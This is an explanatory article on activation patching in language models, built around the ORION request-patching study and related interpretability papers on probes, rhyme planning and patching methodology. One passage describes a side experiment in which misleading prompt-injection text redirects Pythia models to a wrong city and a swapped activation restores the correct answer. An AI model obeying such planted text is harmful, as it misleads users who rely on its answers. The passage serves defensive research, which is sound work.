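# Swapping activations to find where language models process a request and where they retrieve from context

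## How a model's activations are swapped between two prompts

Given a short story set in Valencia and a question asking for the story's city, a language model can answer in one word. To answer correctly, it has to work out what the question asks for and find the matching detail in the story. It isn't obvious from the answer whether these are two separate steps inside the model. The model might first work out what is asked and then look it up, or the two might be so entangled that no stage of the computation separates them.

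In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and checks how the model then answers. If the copied part held what the model had worked out about the first prompt's question, the model should answer that question about the second prompt's story. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried this on 18 openly available models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They mostly got that result, which they named request-patching, provided they copied the state at a suitable depth in the network.

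### The parts of a transformer

All 18 models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token and, in some models, its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model, has 12 layers, while Llama-3.1-70B has 80 and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers.

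A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer has written stays available to the later ones unless some layer actively cancels it. For position k and layer l the rule is:

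z(k, l) = z(k, l−1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l)

Here z is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention adds, and m is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions.

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the available positions and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. These weights set how much each position's value contributes to a sum, which the head transforms and adds to the residual stream at the current position. A head whose query at the end of the prompt matched the key at *Valencia* would carry information about that word there.

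These models predict text from left to right, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The answer therefore depends directly on that one vector, and anything the model uses from the story or the question has to reach the final position through attention.

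### The swap, step by step

An interchange intervention needs a source prompt, x1, and a target prompt, x2. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on x1 and store one activation z, for instance the residual stream at the final position after layer 16.
2. Run the model on x2 up to the same place.
3. Overwrite z with the stored value.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the answer.

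Variengien and Winsor write M(x2 | z ← z(x1)) for the output of model M on prompt x2 when the activation z is set to the value it has on prompt x1.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a hypothetical network that outputs the sum of three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a particular location, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, we run it on that input again but overwrite the supposed subtotal with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, that value is 9 and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. An output of 12 is hard to explain unless that location holds the subtotal and the rest of the network uses it, though a serious test needs many pairs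 of inputs.

Suppose the experimenter overwrites the last-token state, meaning the residual stream at the final position, after layer L. This changes only the final position, from layer L upwards. Earlier positions can't attend to the final one, so their states are the same at every layer as in an ordinary run on the target. At the final position, the layers above L therefore combine a vector from the source with earlier states from the target. The earlier positions include the target's own question, which later attention heads could in principle attend to again.

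Only swaps between the first and last layers can reveal anything about the model, because the architecture determines the result at either end. Overwriting the vector after the last layer must reproduce the source prompt's answer, because the logits depend only on that vector. Overwriting it before the first layer changes nothing if both prompts end in the same token at the same position, because the vector encodes only the token and its position at that stage.

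The swap also moves the whole vector, so it transfers any other differences between the two prompts at that point along with the information of interest. A swap at an earlier position can affect more of the model's computation than one at the end, because every later position can use the altered state.

### Where the method comes from

The swap is based on causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the illness too. The part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin is its indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In its worked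 example, the model continues the prompt "The nurse said that", and the probability of *he* divided by that of *she* is about 0.14. With *man* in place of *nurse*, the ratio is about 13. To measure how much of this shift runs through one neuron, the researchers kept *nurse* in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says *man*, which is essentially an interchange intervention, though under another name. In a related test of gender bias in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

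Researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt under any intervention they like. This makes causal claims much easier to support than in medicine, where researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The term "interchange intervention" belongs to a parallel line of work. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) intervened on the internal vectors of BERT, an older language model, to find out whether it stores the relation between two words (*dance* implies *move*) and reverses it when the sentence contains *not*. A year later, Geiger and colleagues used the method again and connected it to causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

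### Information that a model holds but does not use

An older way to look for information inside a network is to train a second, usually very simple model, called a probe, to predict something from the network's activations. If a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a word is a noun, then the activations contain that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the peak of this work to 2016–2019 and say it produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the fact that information is present.

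Geiger and colleagues show why with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit computes the sum of the first two numbers, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the last number. The output repeats the second unit. A probe can read the subtotal off the first unit without error, but swapping that unit's value does not change the output. If the first unit's value of 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6) is put into the run on (1, 2, 3), the network still outputs 6 rather than 12.

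Information that a probe can decode from a trained network may not affect the network's output. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found that probes recovered the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, but swaps changed the model's judgment in the predicted way at only a few. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap after breaking activations into separate features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

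In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran both probes and swaps on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Each model received the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as *fright*, and had to write the second line. The rhyme might be available to the model only at the rhyme word, or also at the line break that follows. A model that relied on the line break would have constrained the second line's last word before writing any of that line.

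The probe results suggest that models plan the rhyme at the line break. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200 predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the positions after it. This held for the largest model of every family, but in most of the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models the advantage over the next position was indistinguishable from zero. The rhyme word came eight tokens later on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

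The swaps gave a different picture. Ma and Rui took the state at the line break from a run whose first line ended in, say, *fear*, inserted it into the run with *fright*, and counted how many of the new second lines rhymed with *fear*. In Gemma-3-27B up to 63% did, with the strongest effect at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). No other model came close. When they swapped the state at all layers at once, the results for the largest models were:

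| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B scored between 0% and 7% at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B evidently depend on the rhyme, but they retrieve it from the rhyme word while generating text. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to that word and pick up information that no later computation uses.

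The layer-by-layer results are evidence against these models using both copies of the rhyme, with the untouched rhyme word overriding the altered line break. In both models, a swap at the rhyme word still worked at late layers, by which point the line break should already have picked up the original rhyme. If the copy at the line break mattered much, it should have preserved the original rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, swaps at the rhyme word work in the early layers and lose their effect around layer 30, where swaps at the line break begin to work. By then attention has moved the rhyme information to the line break, so changing it at the rhyme word comes too late. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They recorded these heads' output at the line break in a run where only the rhyme word's state came from the source prompt, then inserted only that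 output into an otherwise normal run. This produced the source's rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the rate achieved by swapping the full vector at its best layer. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads never produced the source's rhyme.

To check whether any large disturbance would disrupt the rhyme, the researchers overwrote the state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and almost never got the source's rhyme. They report this control at the rhyme word in two models, but not at the line break. A more serious limit is that all the swaps used the same five pairs of prompts, and in Gemma-3-27B the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the pair.

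The negative results for the smaller models are also contested. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steered models towards a new rhyme by acting on internal features tied to it. With models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, they succeeded about 40% of the time, where the models' normal rhyming accuracy was only 60%. Steering differs from swapping because the experimenter chooses how strongly to push a feature, whereas a swapped state has occurred in a real run. This difference may not fully explain the conflicting results, because Ma and Rui also tried a form of steering and again found nothing at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also finds no effect at the line break in smaller open models, using a method that needs neither features nor a steering strength. The paper no longer claims as a finding that these models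 choose the rhyme only when they write it, since that would be inferred from the absence of an effect.

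## Prompt pairs that separate the request from the context

In the rhyme experiments, the last word of the second line showed which prompt had supplied the rhyme. Separating a question from a story requires more carefully matched prompts. The two prompts should differ in both the question and the story, and each combination of question and story should have a different answer. Variengien and Winsor built ORION (Organized Retrieval Operations for Neural Networks), a collection of prompts for such experiments. It contains 15 tasks from six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern completion and computer code.

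### Contexts as tables, requests as queries

Each ORION prompt comes with an abstract description (C, R). The context C is a table with one row for each item that a request can ask for. For the story set in Valencia, the table is:

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character job |

The request R is a query that picks a value from the table. Variengien and Winsor write it in the style of SQL, a language for searching databases:

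SELECT attribute FROM C WHERE filter = value

The question about the story's city becomes the request `SELECT Name FROM C WHERE Role = City`. Applying the request R to the context C gives the correct answer, R(C), which is always a single token, in this case *Valencia*.

The same notation covers prompts that contain no question. In one code task, the context is a set of variables of different types, and the request is an unfinished function call that needs a circle as an argument. In a translation task, the context is an English article that mentions several people, and the request is part of a French translation that breaks off just before a name. Factual recall fits the notation less well because the context is only the name of a person or country, and the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in training.

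### What the prompts must satisfy

Variengien and Winsor set five requirements for ORION's tasks. The tasks must be "structured", so that every prompt can be described as a context and a request, (C, R), and "flexible", so that they cover different domains and levels of difficulty. Whether a swap can be interpreted depends on the other three requirements, which automatic tests in ORION's code check for every task.

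A task is "decomposable" if every request in it has an answer in every context. Variengien and Winsor call this the most important requirement. Suppose the source prompt asks which sport an athlete plays and the target prompt asks for the capital of France. If the swap moved the request, the model would have to name the sport that France plays. No answer would be correct, so the output could not show whether the request had moved. CounterFact, an existing dataset for studying factual recall, has this problem, so Variengien and Winsor replaced it with two datasets, one about famous people and one about countries. In each, every question applies to every entry.

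"Single token" means that the answer must be one token long and that different requests must have different answers in the same context. If an answer were longer, the next token might be *New*, which could begin either *New York* or *New Orleans*. The second condition rules out a story about a woman named Paris who lives in Paris, because the output *Paris* wouldn't show which question the model had answered. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) deals with a related problem by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. After "Rome is the capital of", the prompt limits the reply to one of five countries or *unknown*, so that the next token will differ meaningfully between prompts.

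"Monotasking" requires exactly one row of the table to match the request. If Alice flies from London to Madrid in a story, both cities are defensible answers to a question about the story's city. An experimenter who counted only *London* would record some correct answers as failures.

### Alice in London and Bob in Paris

Alexandre Variengien, in a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the experiment with two short stories. The source prompt tells of Alice in London and asks for the city. The target tells of Bob in Paris and asks for the character. Without any intervention, the model answers *London* to the source and *Bob* to the target. The experimenter then copies the last-token state from the source run into the target run. Four answers are of interest:

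| Output | Notation | What moved from source to target |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | R2(C2) | Nothing that affected the answer |
| Paris | R1(C2) | The request |
| London | R1(C1) | The answer |
| Alice | R2(C1) | The context without the request |

*Paris* corresponds to the 12 in the addition example, because it results only from combining the source's question with the target's story. *London* does not appear in the target, so it must have come from the swapped state.

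*Alice* would mean that the state carried details of the source's story and that the model used them to answer the target's question. Variengien and Winsor measure only the other three outputs. However, *Alice* is the expected answer in the complementary swap, where the experimenter overwrites every position except the last. If the last-token state already holds the target's request at that layer, the model will apply that request to the source's story.

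The model could also output something else, either because the swap damaged its processing or because the state held something other than a general request. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes several ways a model might retrieve an item from a text. One uses a pointer to the item itself, which fails when the experimenter moves it into a text that lacks the item, as a pointer to *London* would in Bob's story.

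The model could also retrieve an item by its place in the order of the text, which would be harder to detect in the Alice and Bob example. If both stories introduced the character first and the city second, an instruction to fetch the second item would also produce *Paris*. ORION's stories introduce their details in varying orders, so such an instruction would often retrieve the wrong detail.

### When two answers coincide

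If Alice's story also took place in Paris, the output *Paris* would be both R1(C1) and R1(C2), so we couldn't tell from the output whether the state had carried the request or the finished answer. If instead both prompts asked for the city, *Paris* would be both R1(C2) and R2(C2), and a swap that moved the request would look the same as one that did nothing.

The single-token requirement prevents neither case, because it only compares answers within one context. Variengien and Winsor drew their pairs at random from 100 prompts per task. The story tasks have three questions, and each detail of a story takes one of three to five values. If every question and every value is equally common, a third of the pairs have the same question. In 20% to 33% of the rest, the source's question has the same answer in both stories. So only 44% to 53% of all pairs have three different answers in the roles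 of *Bob*, *Paris* and *London*.

Collisions like these cannot produce a high score for R1(C2) alone. The output would match R1(C2) in about a third of pairs if nothing moved, and in 20% to 33% if only the finished answer moved. For the score to be close to the model's normal accuracy, the request must have moved in most of the pairs where moving it would give a different output from those two cases.

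A side experiment with misleading text shows that a swap's effect can be hidden when two answers coincide. Variengien and Winsor inserted a passage between the story and the question that led the model to name a different city. They then swapped in the last-token state from a prompt without such a passage and checked whether the answer changed. In Pythia-12b, a model with 12 billion parameters, the swap changed the answer in 85.5% of cases, but in only 14% when the planted city was also the story's real city. In the smaller Pythia-410m, with a different misleading passage, the rate fell from 70.5% to zero.

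The model may still have copied the planted city, but the output no longer showed it. Variengien and Winsor add that the model might use a different mechanism when the planted and real cities agree. Experimenters can avoid collisions by choosing prompt pairs in which each kind of information leads to a different answer, as in the vision-language study that the section on attention heads describes.

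### Where the source state comes from

The Alice prompt and the Bob prompt are both valid prompts from the same task. If an experimenter instead took the state from an unrelated text with no request, such as a weather report, R1(C2) would not exist. If the model then stopped answering *Bob*, the experimenter would learn that the original state mattered, but not what information it held.

Overwriting the state with zeros has the same limitation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), recommends using zeros only when no contrasting pair of prompts is available. It also warns that zeros are by construction unlike the values a model normally produces.

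Even a valid source prompt can reveal only the properties in which it differs from the target. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Taking activations from an Italian version helps locate where the model represents the language. Taking them from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it processes the landmark. Using a pair of prompts that end in "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part of the model that determines which fact it recalls. In ORION's terms, the landmark belongs to the context, and the choice between city and country belongs to the request.

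Recent studies vary the two parts in a similar way. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the symbol or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) gives every test prompt a fixed counterpart, so that competing methods are evaluated on the same pairs.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters. It starts from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", changes the letter to *p*, the word to *ada*, or both, and measures how far a patch restores the right count. These examples would not show whether a patch moved the request or the context, because both would produce 2 (*apple* contains two p's, and *ada* contains two a's).

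### Noise or a different word

The main comparison of methods for altering prompts dates from 2023. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, started from a prompt that a model answers correctly and made a corrupted version of it. They copied activations from the correct run into the corrupted run and measured how far the original answer returned. Their two methods of corruption were:

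- **Gaussian noise:** add large random numbers to the embeddings of the important words, meaning the vectors with which those words enter the model.
- **Token replacement:** put in a similar word, for example *The Colosseum* for *The Eiffel Tower*.

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, and patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Across different numbers of patched layers, this peak was two to five times as high as the peak with token replacement. Someone who tried only noise would have had much more reason to conclude that the model retrieves facts around layer 16.

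Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct continuation is *Mary*. Certain attention heads copy that name to the output. On 500 ordinary prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, they behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. Under noise, they attended almost equally to both names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

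The researchers then restored the output of the earlier heads that steer the copying. Performance recovered to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they do not claim that noise always exaggerates, since token replacement produced the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They still recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

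The choice of word to replace also affected the results. Experiments that altered the second mention of *John* missed most of the three heads that copy the name. Almost all methods found all three when the experiments altered the first mention of *John* and the name *Mary*.

Their models had at most six billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Variengien and Winsor studied. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites both guides' warning that patching is sensitive to design decisions but does not repeat the comparison. Request-patching avoids the problem with noise because both of its prompts are ordinary text, but the combination of states after the swap is still artificial.

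### Three ways to measure the answer

Accuracy is the share of swaps after which the answer in question is the model's most probable next token. It is easy to understand, but it misses shifts in probability that don't change which token is most probable. If a swap raises *Paris* from 1% to 40% while *Bob* stays ahead at 45%, accuracy stays the same. Measuring the probability of *Paris* captures the increase, and Variengien and Winsor use probability as their main measure of how strongly a swap works.

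Their third measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer in question minus that of a competing answer, here *Paris* minus *Bob*. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. The parts of a transformer add their outputs together, so their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Effects on probabilities are less regular, since raising a logit by 2 can increase the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts all names.

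Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which parts of a model look important. In their factual-recall experiments with token replacement, the total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times as large as at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

Measuring probability also missed a head in GPT-2 small that makes the correct name less likely, while measuring the logit difference detected it. Token replacement had already lowered the name's probability to 0.03, so restoring the harmful head could hardly reduce it further.

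But the logit difference can also improve when a swap only damages the model's state, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose the target run gives *Bob* a logit of 12 and *Paris* a logit of 4, and a perfect transfer of the request would reverse these scores, moving the difference from −8 to 8. If a swap merely scrambles the state and both logits drop to 3, the difference becomes 0, halfway to a perfect transfer, even though the model has not taken over the request and may output an unrelated word. Measuring accuracy or probability instead would avoid this error.

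This danger matters more for request-patching than the missed head does. Variengien and Winsor replace the whole last-token state to see which answer the model then gives, not to measure how much each head contributes to the effect.

### Correcting for chance

A model that ignored the question and picked one of three candidate answers from the story would be right a third of the time. Variengien and Winsor therefore rescale accuracy so that 0 stands for answering a random request and 1 stands for the model's normal accuracy on the task:

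normalized accuracy = (accuracy after the swap − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Suppose there are three equally common questions, and the model normally answers 94% of the prompts correctly and gives R1(C2) after 80% of the swaps. The normalized accuracy is (0.80 − 0.33) / (0.94 − 0.33), or about 0.77, whereas dividing 0.80 by 0.94 would give 0.85. The correction also accounts for pairs in which both prompts ask the same question. Because of these pairs, a swap that changes nothing still matches R1(C2) roughly a third of the time, so its normalized accuracy is close to 0. Normalized accuracy is negative if the model does worse than chance, and it exceeds 1 if the swap improves on normal performance.

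The two accounts of the study differ on how probability is normalized. The paper describes dividing by the average probability that the model normally gives to the correct token, and doesn't mention chance. Alexandre Variengien's forum post describes a scale on which 0 is the probability expected from answering a random question, for instance one third. If the normal probability is 0.85 and the probability after a swap is 0.60, the paper's description gives 0.71 and the post's gives 0.52. The difference matters because the study counts a model-task combination as showing request-patching at 70% or above. Under the paper's description, a swap with no effect would also score about a third in the story tasks, because some pairs share the same question.

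### Varying the wording and the order

In the basic version of the story task, the beginning of the answer depends on the question. A prompt about the city ends with "The story takes place in", and one about the character ends with "The main character is named". Swapping the last-token state would carry over the word *in*, which by itself makes a place more likely than a person, so the model could answer *Paris* partly because of that word.

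Variengien and Winsor therefore made a version in which every answer begins with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. Both prompts now end in the same token, so any difference between their last-token states must have arrived through attention. Only larger models can solve this version. Each question also comes in three phrasings, so the swap is less likely to depend on particular words.

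Another version puts the question before the story. When the question comes last, the states at the story's positions cannot depend on it, because no position can attend to later ones. Puting the question first could let the model single out the city or the character as it reaches them. The states at the target's story positions would then contain information about the target's own request, and a swap at the final position would leave that information in place.

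Request-patching also worked on a mixed task that combines all three versions, so the source may have its question before the story while the target has it after. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the state represents the question's meaning rather than surface features of the text. The result is evidence against a dependence on layout, but the versions share the same stories and the same three topics. They also acknowledge that every request in ORION concerns a single attribute, whereas a question about the job of the character who lives in Paris would require the model to combine two.

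### Keeping only the tasks that a model can solve

Variengien and Winsor analysed only the 106 combinations of model and task with a normal accuracy above 70%. Some such filter is necessary because if a model cannot find *Paris* when the prompt asks for it directly, we learn nothing about the request from its failure to say *Paris* after a swap. But the results describe only models that already do the task well. Without the failures for comparison, the study cannot show whether separating the two steps makes a model succeed.

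The filter also gives large models more weight in the total. Every model with more than six billion parameters passes on all tasks, while smaller ones count only for the tasks they can solve. For factual recall, Variengien and Winsor also dropped every entry for which GPT-2 got any of the three questions wrong, which left 243 people and 94 countries. GPT-2 is fairly weak, so the remaining facts are probably among the best known, and models may retrieve obscure ones differently.

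## What happens when the last token's state is swapped at each layer

We can't tell from a model's design at which depth its last-token state might hold the request, so Variengien and Winsor tried every layer. For each model and task, they drew 100 pairs of prompts at random, swapped the last-token state after one layer at a time, and measured how probable each answer became. The 18 models come from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families. Sixteen are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the other two are Falcon models further trained to follow instructions.

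In the Alice and Bob example, the answer stays *Bob*, R2(C2), if the swap has no effect. It becomes *Paris*, R1(C2), if the swap transfers the request, and *London*, R1(C1), if it transfers the finished answer.

### Pythia-2.8b from the first layer to the last

Variengien and Winsor illustrate the result with Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. They use the version of the story task in which every prompt has the same ending.

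| Layer of the swap | Measured result | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | R2(C2) at 100% of the normal probability | Bob |
| Layers 15 to 16 | R1(C2) at the model's normal accuracy | Paris |
| After layer 27 | R1(C1) at more than 80% of the normal probability | London |

Before layer 13, the swap makes no difference to the answer, so the information needed to answer the target's question can still reach the final position after the swap. The swapped state might already hold a partial version of the source's question, which later layers override when they fetch the target's question from earlier positions.

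When the state is swapped at layer 15 or 16, the model answers the source's question from the target's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. The swapped state must therefore carry enough information about the source's question for the later layers to find the right detail. Those layers must also use that state rather than the target's own question, even though their attention heads can still attend to the question, only a few tokens before the end. If the heads derived the request again from that question, the model would answer *Bob*.

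After the swap, the early layers have processed the wrong story and the later layers have access to the wrong question. Alexandre Variengien's forum post calls the swap a heavy restriction, but only because the early layers lack access to the right context and the later layers lack access to the original request. The model must also succeed despite a competing question, which makes its success more informative than the post suggests.

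In a separate test on Pythia-2.8b, the swap almost completely overrode the target's question. All the source prompts asked for the main character's name, and all the target prompts asked for the season. Without a swap, the model gave the correct name a probability of 0.85 and the correct season 0.51. After a swap at layer 16, the name of the character in the target's story had an average probability of 0.69, and the correct season's probability fell almost to zero. This test used the basic version of the task, so some of the effect could come from the last words of the prompt. The uniform ending rules this out in the main example.

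Swapping the state after layer 27 makes the model output *London*, the answer to the source prompt. The architecture guarantees this only for a swap after the final layer, five layers later. By layer 27, the state evidently contains the answer, and the remaining layers don't replace it with one retrieved from Bob's story. A swap at layer 16 didn't produce *London*, so the information that produces it must take effect at the final position between layers 16 and 27.

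The change from *Bob* to *Paris* happens abruptly between layers 14 and 15, where the normalized accuracy for R1(C2) rises from 0 (chance) to 1 (normal performance). Variengien and Winsor doubt that one layer can turn the words of a question into a usable request. They suggest that much of this processing happens at the question's tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last token. Swapping the last token's state would then show only when the result arrives there.

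### The limit layers and a misprint in their definitions

To compare models and tasks, Variengien and Winsor summarize each series of swaps with three limit layers:

- L1 is the last layer at which the normalized probability of R2(C2), *Bob*, is above 80%. Up to this point the swap leaves the answer essentially unchanged.
- L2 is the layer at which the normalized probability of R1(C2), *Paris*, is highest.
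- L3 is the first layer at which the normalized probability of R1(C1), *London*, is above 80%. From here on, the swap imports the source's answer.

For Pythia-2.8b in the main example, these are layers 13, 16 and 27.

The paper prints two of the definitions incorrectly. Both the version that Variengien and Winsor released in December 2023 and the 2025 conference version have R1(C1) in the definition of L1 and R2(C2) in the definition of L3. Read literally, these definitions would make L1 the last layer, where the swap always gives the source's answer, and would put L3 at or near the first layer. This contradicts the paper's figure, its caption and the explanation that follows each definition. Variengien's forum post lists the three outcomes in the correct order, with *Bob* first and *London* last.

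Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that they chose the 80% threshold arbitrarily. A stricter threshold would move L1 towards the first layer and L3 towards the last. The choice of threshold hardly matters for a transition as sharp as the one around layer 14 in Pythia-2.8b, but L1 or L3 could shift by several layers where one answer gradually replaces another.

L2 doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can be unstable when neighboring layers give similar results. In Pythia-2.8b, swaps at layers 15 and 16 both reach normal accuracy, and layer 16 counts as L2 only because the average probability is slightly higher there. With 100 random pairs per task, a difference of a layer or two in L2 could easily be noise. Some layer always has the highest value, so L2 exists even when request-patching fails. Its position is therefore informative only when considered with the strength of the effect.

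### Results across models and tasks

Variengien and Winsor measure that strength by the normalized probability of R1(C2) at L2. It is at least 70% in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task that passed their accuracy filter, and the forum post reports that it exceeds 90% in 56 of those 98. In the other 42, the model mostly answers the source's question but loses 10% to 30% of its normal probability. The paper and the post describe the normalization differently, as the previous section explained. Both give 98, so they probably report the same calculation, and one of the descriptions is inexact.

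The effect appears in every model, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70b, and in the task that mixes prompt layouts. However, the 106 combinations are not all independent tests, because the story tasks use the same 100 stories and models from one family have much in common. Each score is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of up to 80 layers, chosen using the same pairs the score is computed on.

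In the story tasks, the swapped state might hold only a general preference for city names rather than a question. *Paris* is the only city in Bob's story, so that preference would be enough to select it. The translation results are harder to explain this way. Every candidate answer is a surname, so the model has to find the person whom the translation's unfinished sentence mentions, and request-patching works on these tasks too. But these results have another possible explanation. Within each translation task, only the names in the article vary between prompts, so an instruction to retrieve, say, the sixth name would produce the same output as a request about the sentence's content.

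### A single source prompt for many stories

The main experiment used a new source prompt for every swap. In the side experiment with misleading text, Variengien and Winsor tried to protect a model from prompt injection, which is text that diverts the model from its task. They took the state from a single prompt, which a person had checked, and used it for all targets. All the prompts asked for the story's city. For Pythia-12b, the misleading text was a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that placed the story in the wrong city.

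Replacing the last-token state at layer L2 with the one from the checked prompt raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on prompts with this passage from 15.5% to 97.5%. For the smaller Pythia-410m, with an English passage, accuracy rose from zero to 70.5%. Swaps into prompts without a misleading passage changed accuracy little. Pythia-12b fell from 100% to 98%, and Pythia-410m rose from 97% to 100%.

The city in the checked story was never a possible answer to the target prompts, so copying it could not have counted as success. One stored state evidently made the model look for the city in many different stories. But the test covered only one question and two models from the same family.

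A reader of the forum post asked why a passage in the context should disturb the request if the model handles the two separately. Variengien replied that the passage is meant to act as a request. He guesses that the model ends up looking for the word that follows a repeated phrase, and that the swap restores the original instruction to look for a city. On this view, text that a person would count as context can still shape the request.

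### Where in the network the effect occurs

Every model that can solve the story task with the uniform ending has a range of layers at which R1(C2) stays above 80% of its normal probability. Variengien and Winsor place this range at about 40% to 80% of the model's depth. The range looks the same in the base and instruction-trained Falcon models, which they take as a sign that instruction training changes a model's internals only superficially. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it comes from one task and two instruction-trained models in the same family.

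L2 falls at similar layers for most tasks, even though they range from stories to computer code. The main exception is the induction task, whose prompts list pairs of random strings, such as *etmNX:TzgIS*, and end by repeating the first string of one pair with its colon. The model then has to produce the beginning of the second string in that pair. In ORION's terms, the list of pairs is the context, and the string before the last colon is the request. All three limit layers come earlier in this task than in others, as one would expect if the model only needs to copy a nearby string to form the request.

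In large models, request-patching mostly fails on induction. Variengien and Winsor suspect this is because these models form the request and search for the answer in overlapping layers. The section on multiple mechanisms examines this explanation.

Unlike the other models, Llama 2 70b, the largest in the study, has its L2 between layers 39 and 43 for every task, including induction, with L1 and L3 close by. Variengien and Winsor show the full curves for factual recall, induction and translation, and all three peak at layer 42, roughly halfway through the network. The usual range of 40% to 80% is therefore only a rough guide. If L3 follows soon after L2, a swap at 70% of this model's depth would import the finished answer rather than the request.

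It is unclear whether this pattern comes from the model's size or its architecture, because the study included only one model with 70 billion parameters. Falcon 40b, the nearest in size, has limit layers that are spread out in the usual way.

### Task vectors: instructions inferred from examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) reported a similar effect in prompts that never state the request. It appeared two months before the first version of Variengien and Winsor's paper. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, the model continues with *Yellow*. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model compresses the examples into a "task vector", the state at the last arrow, and then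 applies it to the new word.

To separate these steps, they had to ensure that the vector did not depend on the word it would be applied to, and that the later layers could not consult the examples again. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →".
2. Store the state at the last arrow after layer L.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without any examples.
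4. Overwrite the state at the arrow after layer L with the stored one, and read off the answer.

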